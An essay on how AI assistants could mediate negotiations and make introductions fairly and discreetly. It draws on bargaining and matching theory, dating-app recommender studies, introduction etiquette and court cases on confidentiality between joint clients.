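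In each of the 164 disputes, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some disputes had no mediator, and some had an untrained human mediator. In the rest, a small version of GPT-5 monitored the conversation and rated the need to intervene. When the rating was high enough, the full model wrote a message. Both the human and AI mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue.

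The AI suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it offered a choice between returning the jersey for a full refund and keeping it for a partial one, with both sides updating their reviews. A typical message from a human mediator said only that both sides would have to compromise.

Negative emotion in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI intervened, but did not fall significantly after a human intervened. Another model produced these scores, though, and its ratings barely matched those of human readers for sadness and fear, but matched them better for anger.

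Better suggestions did not clearly lead to more settlements. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human mediator, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In disputes with more room for trade-offs, the AI seemed to help the two sides gain more in total than the human mediators did, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The human mediators were volunteers, and trained mediators might do much better.

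In *ProMediate*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that an AI mediator with instructions based on theories of conflict raised agreement by 10.65% in their hardest simulated talks, compared with 7.01% for a generic one. But models played all the participants, and another model scored how far they agreed. That score can rise when one side gives in, so it can't show that both got a better deal.

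### Who should have the information?

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) measured the gains directly. Two agents running the same model each owned a stock of goods, and each valued the goods that the other had plenty of. Depending on the test, an agent knew only its own values, its own values and which goods the other preferred, or its own values and exactly how much the other valued each good.

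When two Claude Sonnet 5 agents negotiated directly and knew only each other's preferences, they swapped two units for two and achieved the largest possible total gain. When they had exact values, one agent got two units for one because it could more easily see how much the other could give up. That agent did better, but the total gain fell to 75% of the maximum.

The researchers then gave the information to a third copy of the model, which proposed a single trade to maximise the combined gain. Each agent could privately accept or reject the trade. Across 30 markets and four models, the mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum. Direct talks on the same markets did better when the agents knew only each other's preferences. With limited information, direct talks also beat the mediator, because the agents could learn from each other's offers.

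The comparison supports giving sensitive details to a neutral intermediary instead of to the other side. However, the mediator also had a different goal and different rules from the agents, which may have affected the results. Results also varied across the wider set of ten models, and some did better in direct talks when they had exact values.

However, Erdogan and colleagues gave the mediator each agent's true values. This leaves out a serious problem, because a real assistant has to ask its users what they value, and they can lie.

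### Why users would lie about the price

Suppose a shared assistant asks the seller and the buyer for their limits, keeps both secret and sets the price halfway between them. If both are honest, the seller reports £400,000, the buyer reports £430,000 and the price is £415,000. If the seller instead claims that she needs £420,000, the price rises to £425,000 and she gains another £10,000. Confidentiality doesn't prevent this, because her answer affects the price even if the buyer never learns it.

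If she exaggerates too much, her figure will be higher than the buyer's and there will be no sale. To work out how much she should exaggerate, suppose each knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between £380,000 and £460,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) describe the solution in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. On a scale where £380,000 is 0 and £460,000 is 1, a seller with limit $s$ reports $\tfrac{2}{3}s+\tfrac{1}{4}$, and a buyer with limit $b$ reports $\tfrac{2}{3}b+\tfrac{1}{12}$. If each expects the other to do this, neither can gain by reporting anything else.

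The seller therefore reports about £413,300 and the buyer £420,000, and the flat sells for about £416,700. But if the buyer could pay only £415,000, he would report £410,000 and the sale would fail, even though any price between £400,000 and £415,000 would have helped them both. Under these strategies, a sale happens only if the buyer's true limit is at least £20,000 above the seller's.

### The best that any procedure can do

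A cleverer procedure can't avoid this loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can secure every worthwhile sale if all of these conditions hold:

- Each side's limit is private and independent of the other's.
- Each limit could be anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Nobody has to take part if they expect to lose by it.
- No outsider adds money.

The result covers haggling, sealed offers and conversations with an AI. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average gain from completing every worthwhile sale would be

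$$\int_0^1\int_0^b (b-s)\,ds\,db=\frac{1}{6}.$$

The best possible procedure completes a sale only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range. Its average gain is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1}\int_0^{b-1/4}(b-s)\,ds\,db=\frac{9}{64},$$

which is about 84% of $1/6$. The halfway procedure already achieves this when both users exaggerate by the right amounts. It misses 44% of worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

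An outside subsidy could remove the problem. A company could charge the buyer the seller's £400,000 limit and pay the seller the buyer's £430,000. Neither user's own figure would affect the price they faced, so neither would have a reason to lie. But the company would lose £30,000 on this sale and an average of £13,300 for every pair that asked for help. Its total losses would be as large as the total value of the worthwhile sales to the users.

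Even without a subsidy, an assistant could at least make it safe for users to be honest. It would ask for their true limits and then apply the exaggerations itself, so the seller who reported £400,000 would get the same £416,700 as before. But if her buyer could pay only £415,000, the assistant would have to refuse a sale that it knew would benefit them both. If it allowed such sales, users would learn to exaggerate again. It also couldn't truthfully tell the buyer and seller that no price would suit them both.

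A fixed price is simpler. The assistant could set a price of £420,000 based on recent sales and ask each user privately whether they would accept it. Since neither user's answer can change the price, neither gains by lying, whatever they believe about the other.

The table compares these procedures for limits between £380,000 and £460,000. It also includes a broker who sets the rules to maximise its own profit, which Myerson and Satterthwaite also analysed. The gains are averages over all pairs, including those with no reason to trade.

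| Procedure | Worthwhile sales completed | Average total gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale, with a subsidy | 100% | £13,300 | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | 56% | £11,250 | 84% |
| Fixed price of £420,000 | 50% | £10,000 | 75% |
| Broker maximising its own profit | 25% | £6,700, of which the broker keeps £3,300 | 50% |

A single take-it-or-leave-it offer from the buyer, with no assistant, would also capture 75% of the possible gain on these ranges, so a neutral assistant could add at most nine percentage points. A profit-seeking assistant could do more harm than that, because it would complete a sale only when the limits were at least £40,000 apart. The flat's buyer and seller, whose limits are £30,000 apart, would get no deal.

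The 84% figure depends on the ranges. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best procedure secures at least half of the possible gain, however likely the different limits are. In some cases it can't do noticeably better than half. Before this proof, mathematicians knew only that the guaranteed share was between 32% and 74%.

An assistant might do better than these limits allow for a while because many people tell the truth out of habit. The limits also don't apply if only a few values are possible. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's minimum is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's maximum is either $0 or $3, so a fixed price of $2 allows every worthwhile sale.

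The same reasoning applies to other terms when one side bears a cost that only they know. If moving early would cost the seller £1,000, she could claim it would cost £2,500 in the hope of a larger payment. But if both users want the same thing, such as a written record of what the sale includes, neither has a reason to lie about it. This may be why an AI can improve the details of a deal more easily than its price.

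### How should a neutral assistant divide the gains?

Requiring both users to accept a proposal ensures that neither expects to lose by it, but it doesn't make the division fair. Any payment between £1,000 and £3,000 for early completion leaves both better off. At £2,900, the seller gains £1,900 and the buyer gains only £100, but the buyer is still better off accepting than refusing.

Equal division is the natural default, because a neutral has no reason to favour either user. Erdogan and colleagues score the balance of an agreed price $p$ as

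$$\frac{4(b-p)(p-s)}{(b-s)^2},$$

where $s$ and $b$ are the seller's and buyer's limits. The score is 1 at the midpoint and 0 if one side gets everything. For the flat, £415,000 scores 1, £420,000 scores 0.89 and £428,000 scores 0.25.

An assistant can calculate this score only if it has both true limits, but a rule of exact equality gives users a reason to lie about their limits, which would make the split unequal. A fixed price of £420,000 gives the seller £20,000 and the buyer £10,000, but it gives neither of them a reason to mislead the assistant. For the price, that seems better than a split that is equal only according to the limits the users report. An equal split is more reasonable for smaller terms, where the users have less to gain by lying.

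Human mediators sometimes propose terms away from the midpoint. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications*, such a proposal can be just as neutral as the midpoint if the mediator presents it as a realistic outcome that both sides may accept for their own reasons. That is sensible for one mediator and one dispute, but an assistant that handles a million sales could move a lot of money from buyers to sellers by slightly favoring sellers each time. Its company therefore needs a rule that it can state and defend.

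The assistant also has to choose a starting point for measuring each user's gain, and after a first deal the natural choice is that deal. A seller who bargained badly and accepted £401,000 would then keep her poor price and get half of any later improvement. If users expected the assistant to reopen the price, they would have the same reasons to hide their limits and deadlines as before, even though correcting it may seem fairer. A neutral assistant should therefore leave the agreed price alone unless both users ask to change it, and it should not call the result a fair price.

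### Could users detect a tilt?

A user can't tell from one deal whether the assistant favours the other side. If the assistant proposes that the buyer pay £2,800 for early completion, he sees only that this is less than the £3,000 he would save. The seller's £1,000 cost is confidential, so he can't tell that she is getting nine-tenths of the gain. Waldman notes a similar problem with human mediators, whose duty of confidentiality helps people speak frankly but also discourages discussion of the mediators' tactics.

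The company or an outside tester can detect favouritism much better by running many trials with invented users, whose true limits and costs the tester chooses, and measuring each side's share of the gain. The tester can swap the users' writing styles, which of them the assistant interviews first, and which has the more expensive subscription. If a swap changes how the gain is split, the assistant is favouring someone.

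The order of speaking can greatly affect who benefits. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining tests, when both sides knew each other's limits, a GPT-5.1 seller got 97.3% of the gain if it made the only offer and 0.4% if the buyer did. These agents were bargaining for themselves, so a mediator may behave differently, but a tester should check whether it favours the user who speaks to it first.

Users can check more for themselves if the company publishes its rule and ordinary software does the arithmetic. Suppose the rule splits the reported gain from early completion in half. Each user could keep a sealed record of both users' figures, and after the sale they could agree to open the records and check that the payment was correct. Opening the records would be harmless for a buyer and seller who never deal with each other again, but a tenant who revealed how much more rent she could have paid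 might regret it at the next renewal.

Companies should also publish the average share each group receives. A shop that uses the assistant for thousands of sales is a more valuable customer than someone buying one pair of shoes, so the assistant's company could profit from slightly favoring shops. No single buyer would notice the bias, but it would show up in a comparison of shops' and consumers' shares across many test cases.

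## How should an assistant introduce people to each other?

A dating service or a recruiter decides who meets, whereas the buyer and the seller of the flat had found each other before either asked for help. Users can gain at one another's expense even before any negotiation, because two people may want the same partner or the same job. The service also has to describe people to strangers who may turn them down.

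### Who gets their first choice?

Suppose Anna and Adam are looking for work, and a bakery and a bookshop have one job each. All four tell the same assistant what they want, and all would rather have their second choice than no match.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Bakery | Bookshop |
| Adam | Bookshop | Bakery |
| Bakery | Adam | Anna |
| Bookshop | Anna | Adam |

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) describes the best-known procedure for matching people on two sides. Everyone on one side proposes to their first choice. Everyone on the other side provisionally keeps the best proposal they have received and rejects the rest. Those who were rejected propose to their next choice, and this continues until nobody has a proposal left to make. The provisional acceptances then become final.

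If the candidates propose, Anna applies to the bakery and Adam to the bookshop. Each employer has only one application and keeps it, so both candidates get their first choice. If the employers propose, the bakery approaches Adam and the bookshop approaches Anna, and both employers get their first choice.

Both results are stable, which means no candidate and employer would both rather have each other than the matches they got. When the candidates propose, the bakery would still prefer Adam, but Adam already has the job he likes best. Stability matters because people can ignore a service's advice. If Adam and the bakery both preferred each other to their matches, they could make their own arrangement.

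Gale and Shapley proved that their procedure always gives a stable result, and that every proposer does at least as well in it as in any other stable result. Whoever decides which side proposes therefore favours that side. The decision doesn't affect who ends up with nobody, though. Roth's 2007 review, *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, cites a proof that the same people go unmatched in every stable result.

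Gale and Shapley discussed the same conflict using an example with two colleges and two applicants. They gave the applicants their first choices because, they argued, colleges exist for students and not the other way round. A recruiter could similarly argue that a job usually matters more to the candidate than filling one vacancy matters to the company. This reasoning doesn't favor either side of a dating service, since neither exists for the other.

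Dating services still have to decide who goes first. Bumble was known for making women send the first message, but Fullerton (2026) reports in *Dating Appdates (Sep '26)* that it has dropped that rule. The rule settled which side approached, but it did not guarantee women their best stable partners, because a first message is only one step of the full procedure. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (2019) describes theoretical work in which letting only one side search made users better off overall, because looking through profiles takes effort.

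### Can everyone afford to be honest?

The bakery can do better by lying. Suppose the candidates propose, and the bakery falsely tells the assistant that it would never hire Anna. The bakery rejects her application, so she applies to the bookshop, which prefers her to Adam and drops him. Adam then applies to the bakery, which hires him. Both employers now have their first choice, and both candidates have their second.

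Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no procedure that always gives a stable result can make honesty the best policy for everyone. The example with two candidates and two employers shows why. A stable procedure has to choose one of the two results. If it chooses the one the candidates prefer, the bakery can gain by ruling out Anna, and if it chooses the one the employers prefer, Anna can gain by ruling out the bookshop.

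Roth also proved that in a procedure where the candidates propose, no candidate can gain by misstating what they want. The assistant can therefore truthfully advise candidates to list jobs in their real order, but it can't truthfully tell employers that they have nothing to gain by misstating their own preferences.

An assistant that tries to be fair to both sides can give people on both sides a reason to lie about their preferences. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, three men and three women have a stable arrangement in which everyone marries their second choice, but any one of the six could get their first choice by refusing everybody else, as long as the other five stayed honest. Tossing a coin to decide which side proposes doesn't remove the reason to lie, because the bakery's lie works if the candidates propose and does it no harm if the employers do.

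Lying is risky for someone who doesn't know what the others want. If the bookshop had preferred Adam, it would have kept him, and the bakery would have hired nobody because it had ruled out Anna. In a service with thousands of users, few could work out which lie would help them.

If the bakery asks whether to mark Anna as acceptable, a shared assistant could work out which answer is best for the bakery, because it has everyone's list. But that answer depends on what Anna, Adam and the bookshop disclosed in private, so the assistant should not use their lists to advise the bakery on its own. It may explain the procedure to anyone who asks, including the fact that employers can sometimes gain by leaving people out.

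### Scoring mutual interest

Nobody can rank thousands of strangers, so large services predict who will like whom. Unlike a film recommender, which only has to predict what the viewer wants, a recommender that suggests people to each other has to account for what both people want, because both must agree to a match.

Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, studied how this works on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had more than 1.5 million users. Men usually send the first "like". If the woman likes the man back, the two have a match and can exchange messages. CoupLink estimates the chance of a match between man $i$ and woman $j$ as

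$$\delta_{ij}=\lambda_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,\lambda_j\,\beta_{ij},$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the chances that each of them logs in, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the chance that he likes her profile, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the chance that she likes him back.

Suppose a man and two women each log in half the time. He has a 40% chance of liking the first woman and she has a 10% chance of liking him back, so their chance of matching is 1%. He has only a 20% chance of liking the second woman, but she has a 40% chance of liking him back, so their chance is 2%. The recommender ranks the second woman higher, although he would probably prefer the first.

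This method produces far more matches than ranking people by one side's interest. In a simulation based on CoupLink's data, with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, it raised the average number of matches per man from 0.040 to 0.123 a day. Likes per woman fell from 5.4 to 3.7 a day because the men wasted fewer. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) reports a similar improvement in a smaller simulation with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other. Expected matches rose from 78.9 to 132.9 when the score included both people's interest.

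### What happens to people whom few choose?

A recommender that ranks every pair by the chance of a match keeps showing the same few people. Before Sekiya and colleagues changed anything, the top 0.1% of women in the Tokyo region received 4.6% of all recommendations, 46 times an equal share. They stood out mainly because they liked back so many men. But after matching, they and the men exchanged messages only about a third as often as other pairs did. Many other women in the simulations were never recommended to anyone.

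A match is worth less to a man if the woman has several others that day. To allow for this, Sekiya and colleagues assumed that each woman pursues one of her day's matches, chosen at random. If she expects $\mu$ matches, each one then counts as

$$\frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu}$$

of a full match. With one expected match a day the figure is 63%, and with five it is 20%.

They then limited how many matches the recommender could aim at any one woman. The software goes through all possible pairs, starting with the likeliest match. It recommends the woman to the man if he has room on his list and her expected matches for the day are still below 1.5. This gives the same result as a version of Gale and Shapley's procedure in which each woman can hold several proposals up to a limit. The limit affects only the most recommended women. In the simulation it had these effects:

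| Average per day | Existing recommender | With the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches per man | 0.118 | 0.093 | −21% |
| Matches per man, discounted for crowding | 0.058 | 0.062 | +7% |
| A woman's chance of at least one match | 8.6% | 9.3% | +8% |
| A man's chance of at least one match | 4.9% | 4.0% | −19% |

Women gained, while men matched less often but had better prospects with each match. Someone has to decide whether that is an improvement, just as someone has to decide which side proposes.

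CoupLink tried the limit on real users in the Tokyo region for two weeks in January 2026 and kept its old recommender in the regions around Osaka and Nagoya. Compared with women in those regions, women around Tokyo each received about 0.26 more likes per day. Their chance of a match did not clearly change, and people sent slightly fewer messages, though that result was weak. When Sekiya and colleagues left out the top 0.1% of women each day, both sexes had a somewhat better chance of a match and messaging was unchanged.

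Leaving those women out makes the new system look better, because it was designed to shift attention from them to everyone else. With only two areas to compare, even the statistically significant results are suggestive at best. The trial does support the modest conclusion that a service can spread attention more widely without an obvious loss to most of its users.

Tomita and Yokoyama looked for a recommender that would leave nobody envying anyone else's place in other people's lists. Their method maximises the product of everyone's expected matches rather than the total. The product falls to almost nothing if one person's expected matches do, so nobody can be left out. In the simulation with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, maximising the product gave 136.0 expected matches and almost no envy, compared with 136.4 matches and about 20 cases of envy among the 75 when maximising the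 total.

That is a very small loss for the gain in fairness, but people's tastes in this simulation were unrelated. When many users want the same few people, every method produces fewer matches and most produce more envy. An absence of envy also doesn't mean equal success, because a man whom few women like may have a fair place in their lists and still get hardly any matches.

A service can also spread attention too far. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, uses the example of a job site, where a candidate's chances depend on the employers she sees and on how many stronger applicants the site sends to them. If the site shows her jobs she doesn't want in order to keep the popular ones free for others, it sacrifices her interests for theirs. A human agent who did this would break Millett's no inhibition principle, because he would knowingly serve one client less well to help another.

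Tomita's method recalculates each candidate's list in turn, until every candidate has nearly the best list they could get given what the other candidates see. In tests on invented data and on data from a large dating platform, it produced more expected matches than the older methods. However, it optimizes the lists only for candidates, and employers just receive the resulting applications, so using it means treating the service as one for candidates.

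### Ask both before naming either

A good recommendation can still embarrass someone if the service handles the introduction badly. One rule in business is to ask both people whether they would like to meet before introducing them. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson proposed it in AVC's *The Double Opt-In Introduction* (2009), after years of sending and receiving email introductions, many of them unwanted. Feng (2026) explains in *The double opt-in intro* that nobody then has to decline in front of a stranger. The person who wants the introduction writes a short paragraph about themselves, the introducer forwards it, and the introduction goes ahead only after a written yes.

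An AI assistant should also consider people for introductions only if they have already signed up for them. Two people in the same city might each tell ChatGPT that they are lonely without asking it to find them a partner. If it described one to the other, even without a name, it would be using a private conversation for something that person never agreed to.

Whoever the assistant asks first risks saying yes and then being turned down by the other person. Asking the choosier person first makes this less likely. Suppose Leila accepts 60% of the introductions she is offered and Omar accepts 20%, and their answers are independent. They will meet in 12% of cases whoever is asked first. If the assistant asks Leila first, she says yes and Omar then turns her down in 48% of cases. If it asks Omar first, he says yes and Leila then turns him down in only 8% of cases, and when he refuses, she never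 hears about it.

A guide on the start-up news site AlleyWatch recommends asking the less powerful person first. The introducer asks only whether they would like to meet "people like" the other person, and gets permission to pass on some of their details. If the more powerful person then declines, the less powerful one doesn't learn who it was. The disadvantage is that a stranger has read the less powerful person's details and chosen not to meet them.

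When people join, an assistant can ask each of them to approve a short description of themselves and decide what sort of person may read it. For a particular match, it can then ask the choosier person first and, if they agree, ask the other. The second person may guess that the first has already agreed, but this does little harm while neither knows the other's name.

### What may each person learn?

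Waiting to give names protects people only if the rest of what the assistant tells them is discreet too. These rules would suit most introductions:

| | While asking each person | After both agree | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A description that fits many people | Name and contact details | Nothing more |
| Reasons for the match | Facts the other person has approved | The same facts, with more detail if both wish | Nothing more |
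| Past rejections | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sensitive traits | Nothing, unless the person wants them mentioned | The person decides what to tell | Nothing |

A description can identify someone without a name. "A nurse in her thirties who likes walking" is safe in London, but "the finance director of a brewery in Leeds" may fit only one person. This matters most in hiring, because a candidate's current employer may use the same recruiter. Before describing candidates to anyone, the assistant should ask them which companies must not hear about them.

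People benefit from knowing why they were matched, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, advises introducers to explain the reasons to both people beforehand. But some reasons may be private. When Marie Lansley talked to the dating app Known, the AI voice remarked on her divorce at 36, according to the South China Morning Post. If such an app matched her with a man partly because he was also divorced, a summary that mentioned this would reveal each person's divorce to the other. The app could write the summary using only descriptions that both have approved. It should then present these as some of the reasons, since calling them the only ones would be false.

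A question to one user can reveal something private about another. A woman with epilepsy might want to meet only men who would be comfortable with it. If the service asks a man how he feels about epilepsy just before it suggests her, he can easily guess that she has it. When people join, the service should ask all of them how they feel about epilepsy and other conditions.

People may choose a romantic partner for reasons that employers can't legally use in hiring. Someone can decline to date a woman because she is pregnant, but in many countries an employer can't refuse to hire her for that reason. If a candidate tells an AI recruiter that she is pregnant, it should introduce her to the same employers, in the same words, as it would have if she hadn't mentioned it.

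An assistant can easily avoid telling a fourth employer that three others have turned a candidate down, but it is harder to keep past rejections from affecting whom it introduces. A score for mutual interest depends on predictions about who will say yes, and CoupLink makes these partly from users' past behaviour. A man whom many women have ignored may therefore be shown to fewer women, even if nobody discloses the refusals. This spares him some disappointment, but it can also keep him from meeting a woman who would have liked him. A service could reduce this risk by regularly showing every user to some people it does not predict will say yes, to check whether its predictions are still right.

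### How to say no for someone

In a two-sided introduction, the introducer may have to tell one person that the other has declined. One reader of Wilson's post complained on AVC that the method takes at least three emails, and more if someone declines. The reader compared the method with speed dating, where the organisers pass on contact details only if both people want to meet.

The simplest way to decline is to say nothing. This hides the rejection on a service where users send likes to many people. On CoupLink, a man whose like goes unanswered can't tell whether the woman rejected him or hasn't logged in. Silence hides a rejection less well on a service that suggests few people. TechSpot's *Singapore is testing a dating app that gives users one match* (2026) describes FirstDate, an app Singapore's government is testing that offers one match at a time. If a user says yes to her only match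 and then receives a different one, she will probably conclude that he said no.

If silence would confuse the user, the assistant can send one fixed sentence, such as "This introduction isn't going ahead." The sentence is true whether the other person declined, left the service, met someone else or was never asked. As with a refusal to discuss secrets, the wording and timing must be the same in every case, so the service could send all such news in a weekly update.

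The assistant should not invent an excuse for a rejection. If it tells Leila that Omar has met someone else and she then sees him on the same service, she has been both rejected and deceived. An invented excuse may also accidentally reveal something, such as that he is still looking for a different kind of person.

Requests to meet a named person need more care, because the person asking can tell who refused. In *Why I Won't Promise You an Intro*, the investor Neumann says he never promises to make an introduction, and an assistant shouldn't either. If it promises a founder that it will ask a particular investor and no introduction follows, the founder knows that the investor said no. If it promises only to consider the request, the founder can't tell whether the investor refused or the assistant never asked.

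These rules apply before people meet. After three dates or a final interview, a fixed automated message is a poor substitute for a personal reply. Dani Cohen, the business owner in San Diego, found even an AI-written farewell better than silence. The assistant can help write a farewell, but the sender should decide what it says.

Job candidates also want to know why they failed. A recruiter can help without exposing any employer by waiting until several have turned the candidate down and then reporting what the rejections had in common. If the recruiter says, "Most of these jobs went to people with more sales experience," the candidate learns what to work on. If only one employer has refused her, a similar remark would disclose that employer's private opinion.

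### How AI matchmakers work

Known gives a good idea of what the new services collect. It asked Lansley about topics ranging from her education to her past relationships. Her interview lasted 15 minutes, and *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) describes others that lasted 30. These interviews record what people would tell a matchmaker in confidence, as well as what they would choose to show strangers on an ordinary dating profile.

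The app gives each user much less information than it has collected. Lansley got one match with a written summary. He was not her type, and she was not keen to pay the US$15 required to meet him. Known has also held a party where guests opened envelopes to see whom the AI had chosen for them. This is entertaining, but a guest who dislikes the choice has to decline with that person in the room, which asking both people beforehand is supposed to prevent.

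Other companies promise a similar break with the older apps. Justin McLeod, who founded the dating app Hinge, has started Overtone to do away with dating-app norms. Fullerton (2026) calls the plan vague in *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)*.

An AI recruiter that interviews both sides would hold even more valuable secrets. It might know that the candidate would accept £45,000 and that the employer could pay £55,000. To decide whether they should meet, it only needs to know whether their ranges overlap. It can tell the employer about the candidate's experience and give the candidate the job description without revealing either limit. Each side can still infer from the introduction that the other's limit is not hopelessly far from its own.

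### Who gains from a longer search?

A matchmaker's income can depend on how long people keep looking. Suppose a dating service charges £20 a month. Each month, 10% of its users find a partner and leave, and another 10% give up. The average user stays for five months and pays £100, and half of all users eventually find someone.

Now suppose the service improves its recommendations, so that 20% of users find a partner each month and only 5% give up. Four in five users now succeed, but the average stay falls to four months and the average payment to £80. The service earns a fifth less from each person, so it needs a quarter more new users to make up the difference. It may well get them, because happy couples tell their friends, but that takes time, while the service loses the subscription income immediately.

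A different fee would reverse the incentive. If the service charged £160 only when a user found a partner, the improvement would raise its average income per user from £80 to £128. But the service would have to find out who had succeeded, and users could avoid the fee by leaving without saying they had found a partner. It would also gain from persuading people to settle for someone. Known charges for each meeting, and a company paid that way earns most from people who go on many first dates and never find anyone.

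Recruiters who charge the employer a share of the candidate's salary have mixed incentives. At 20%, a recruiter would earn £10,400 if the candidate got £52,000 and £9,000 if she got £45,000. The recruiter gains only £1,400 from the higher salary but loses the whole fee if the talks fail, and so would rather she accepted £45,000 today than risked the job for £7,000 more.

None of this shows that any service deliberately hides its best matches. A company can prolong the search unintentionally by measuring the wrong thing. In the CoupLink simulation, ranking women by men's interest alone produced 46% more likes than scoring mutual interest, but only a third as many matches, so a manager who judged the recommender by likes would have chosen the worse one. CoupLink's managers closely monitor whether each user gets at least one match, partly because people who get none tend to leave.

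Competition limits how far a service can go in holding back good matches. Fullerton (2026) reports in *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* that dating apps have been losing users, and that Bumble sold for $1.3 billion in November 2026, a fraction of its value when it went public. Frustrated users eventually leave, but someone who has been single for a year can't easily tell whether the app held back good matches or had none to offer.

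Public services have less reason to keep people searching. Tokyo's government runs an AI matchmaking app in response to Japan's low birth rate, and *Tokyo lets AI play matchmaker* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports 265 marriages since 2024. Some of those people would have married without the app, so the figure is a poor measure of how well it matches people. The city also has its own interest in marriages and children, and some users may want neither.

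An outside auditor could check whether a commercial service delays introducing users to their best matches. The service already predicts how likely each pair is to match, so the auditor could use those predictions to check whether users see their most promising matches in the first weeks or only later. The auditor could also compare the people a user sees just before her subscription renews with those she sees just after. If the best matches regularly appeared a few days before the renewal date, the company would have to explain why.

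## What if one user is deceiving or endangering the other?

A dating service can usually keep quiet about a man's divorce without harming the woman he meets, but keeping quiet about an infection he could give her is much harder to defend. Doctors, lawyers and therapists with two clients have often faced such secrets, and one of the clearest cases involved a couple who were trying to be careful.

### The couple who went for tests together

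In November 1998 a woman and her future husband went to a Sydney clinic for HIV tests. They had been using protection and wanted to know whether they could safely stop once they married. Dr Harvey saw them together and told them to come back in about a week. He did not ask how they wanted to receive the results. The woman assumed that each of them would see both results, which the trial judge considered reasonable.

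She tested negative for HIV and he tested positive. The receptionist gave her a copy of her own report but told her his was confidential. He then claimed he had tested negative too, and showed her a fake report. They married in July 1999, and she caught HIV around that time. Months later, she found the real report among his papers.

She sued the doctors, who relied on a state law about HIV. The law required anyone who learned another person's HIV status while providing a service to take all reasonable steps to keep it from others, unless that person consented. Breaking this rule was a crime, so the doctors argued that they could not lawfully have protected her.

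In *Harvey & 1 Ors v. PD* (2004), the Supreme Court of New South Wales blamed Dr Harvey for what he failed to do at the couple's joint visit, before there was any test result to keep secret. He should have explained that he needed each partner's consent to share results, asked how they wanted to receive them, and raised the possibility that only one of them would test positive. The trial judge had found that both would have agreed to share, and that the woman would have ended the relationship if the man had refused. Either way, he could not have fooled her with a fake report. The court dismissed the doctors' appeal against an award of A$727,437.

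The timing matters because a doctor who already has a positive result can hardly ask the patient's partner anything without hinting at it. Before the test, he can ask them both the same question without revealing anything.

One judge would have gone further and held that Dr Harvey should have told her the result, because he thought the man had tacitly consented by coming to the clinic with her. The chief justice was inclined to require express consent, because people may avoid testing if they can't be sure who will find out.

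The trial judge also criticised the clinic for treating the couple as unrelated patients after their joint visit. The woman came back for contraceptive pills, and later for vaccinations before a trip to her partner's home country, but neither patient's card mentioned the joint visit, so nobody asked about her plans. The chief justice was not convinced that better records would have prevented the infection. Still, an AI company that keeps users' memories separate would have the same gap in its records. Separation makes sense for strangers, but two people who open a joint session have told the company that they are connected, so it should ask them then what each of them may learn.

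### When a couple share a lawyer

A New Jersey law firm learned a client's secret from someone other than the client. In 1997 a husband and wife hired the firm to write wills leaving their property to each other. If the wife died first, the property she left her husband could later pass to his children, including any she did not know about. Before the couple signed, another department of the firm agreed to represent a woman who said the husband was the father of her child. The firm missed the connection when it checked for conflicts of interest because a clerk had misspelled the couple's surname.

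When the firm discovered the conflict, it stopped representing the child's mother. It told the husband that if he didn't tell his wife about the child, the firm would tell her that the child existed, but not who the child was. He went to court to stop the firm from telling her.

In *A. v. B. v. Hill Wallack* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court let the firm tell the wife about her husband's child. State rules allowed lawyers to reveal a secret if this was necessary to correct a client's fraud that their own work had furthered. The court read "fraud" broadly enough to cover the husband's use of the firm's services while hiding the child, because each spouse could expect the other to mention any child who might inherit. The firm had also learned about the child from the child's mother, not from the husband. Both spouses had signed letters warning that information from one could become available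 to the other, although the letters did not expressly permit the firm to pass it on.

Florida lawyers must keep a similar secret. *Joint Representation of Spouses in Estate Planning*, an article in the Florida Bar's journal, explains the state's Advisory Opinion 95-4, which the Bar approved in 1997. In the opinion's example, a husband tells the couple's lawyer that another firm has amended his will to benefit a woman he is having an affair with. The lawyer must not tell the wife, even if the lawyer thinks she would suffer badly from not knowing.

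Supporters of disclosure had argued that couples expect a joint lawyer to share everything. The Florida committee replied that predicting a typical client's expectations was "risky business", and that lawyers needed an unambiguous rule. The group of lawyers who had requested the opinion also argued that when the husband confided in the lawyer alone, he ended any agreement that the lawyer would share what he said.

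The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 296*, adopted in 2000, takes a similar position on a different kind of deception. A law firm had obtained a work visa for an employee while acting for both her and her employer. She later admitted inventing her qualifications. The firm could not tell the employer without her consent, although the employer had signed the application under penalty of perjury. It had to ask for her consent or urge her to tell the employer herself, and withdraw if that failed. The Bar conceded that the result might seem unpalatable, but reasoned that clients who fear disclosure tell their lawyers less. The Bar notes that its 2007 rule changes substantively affected the opinion.

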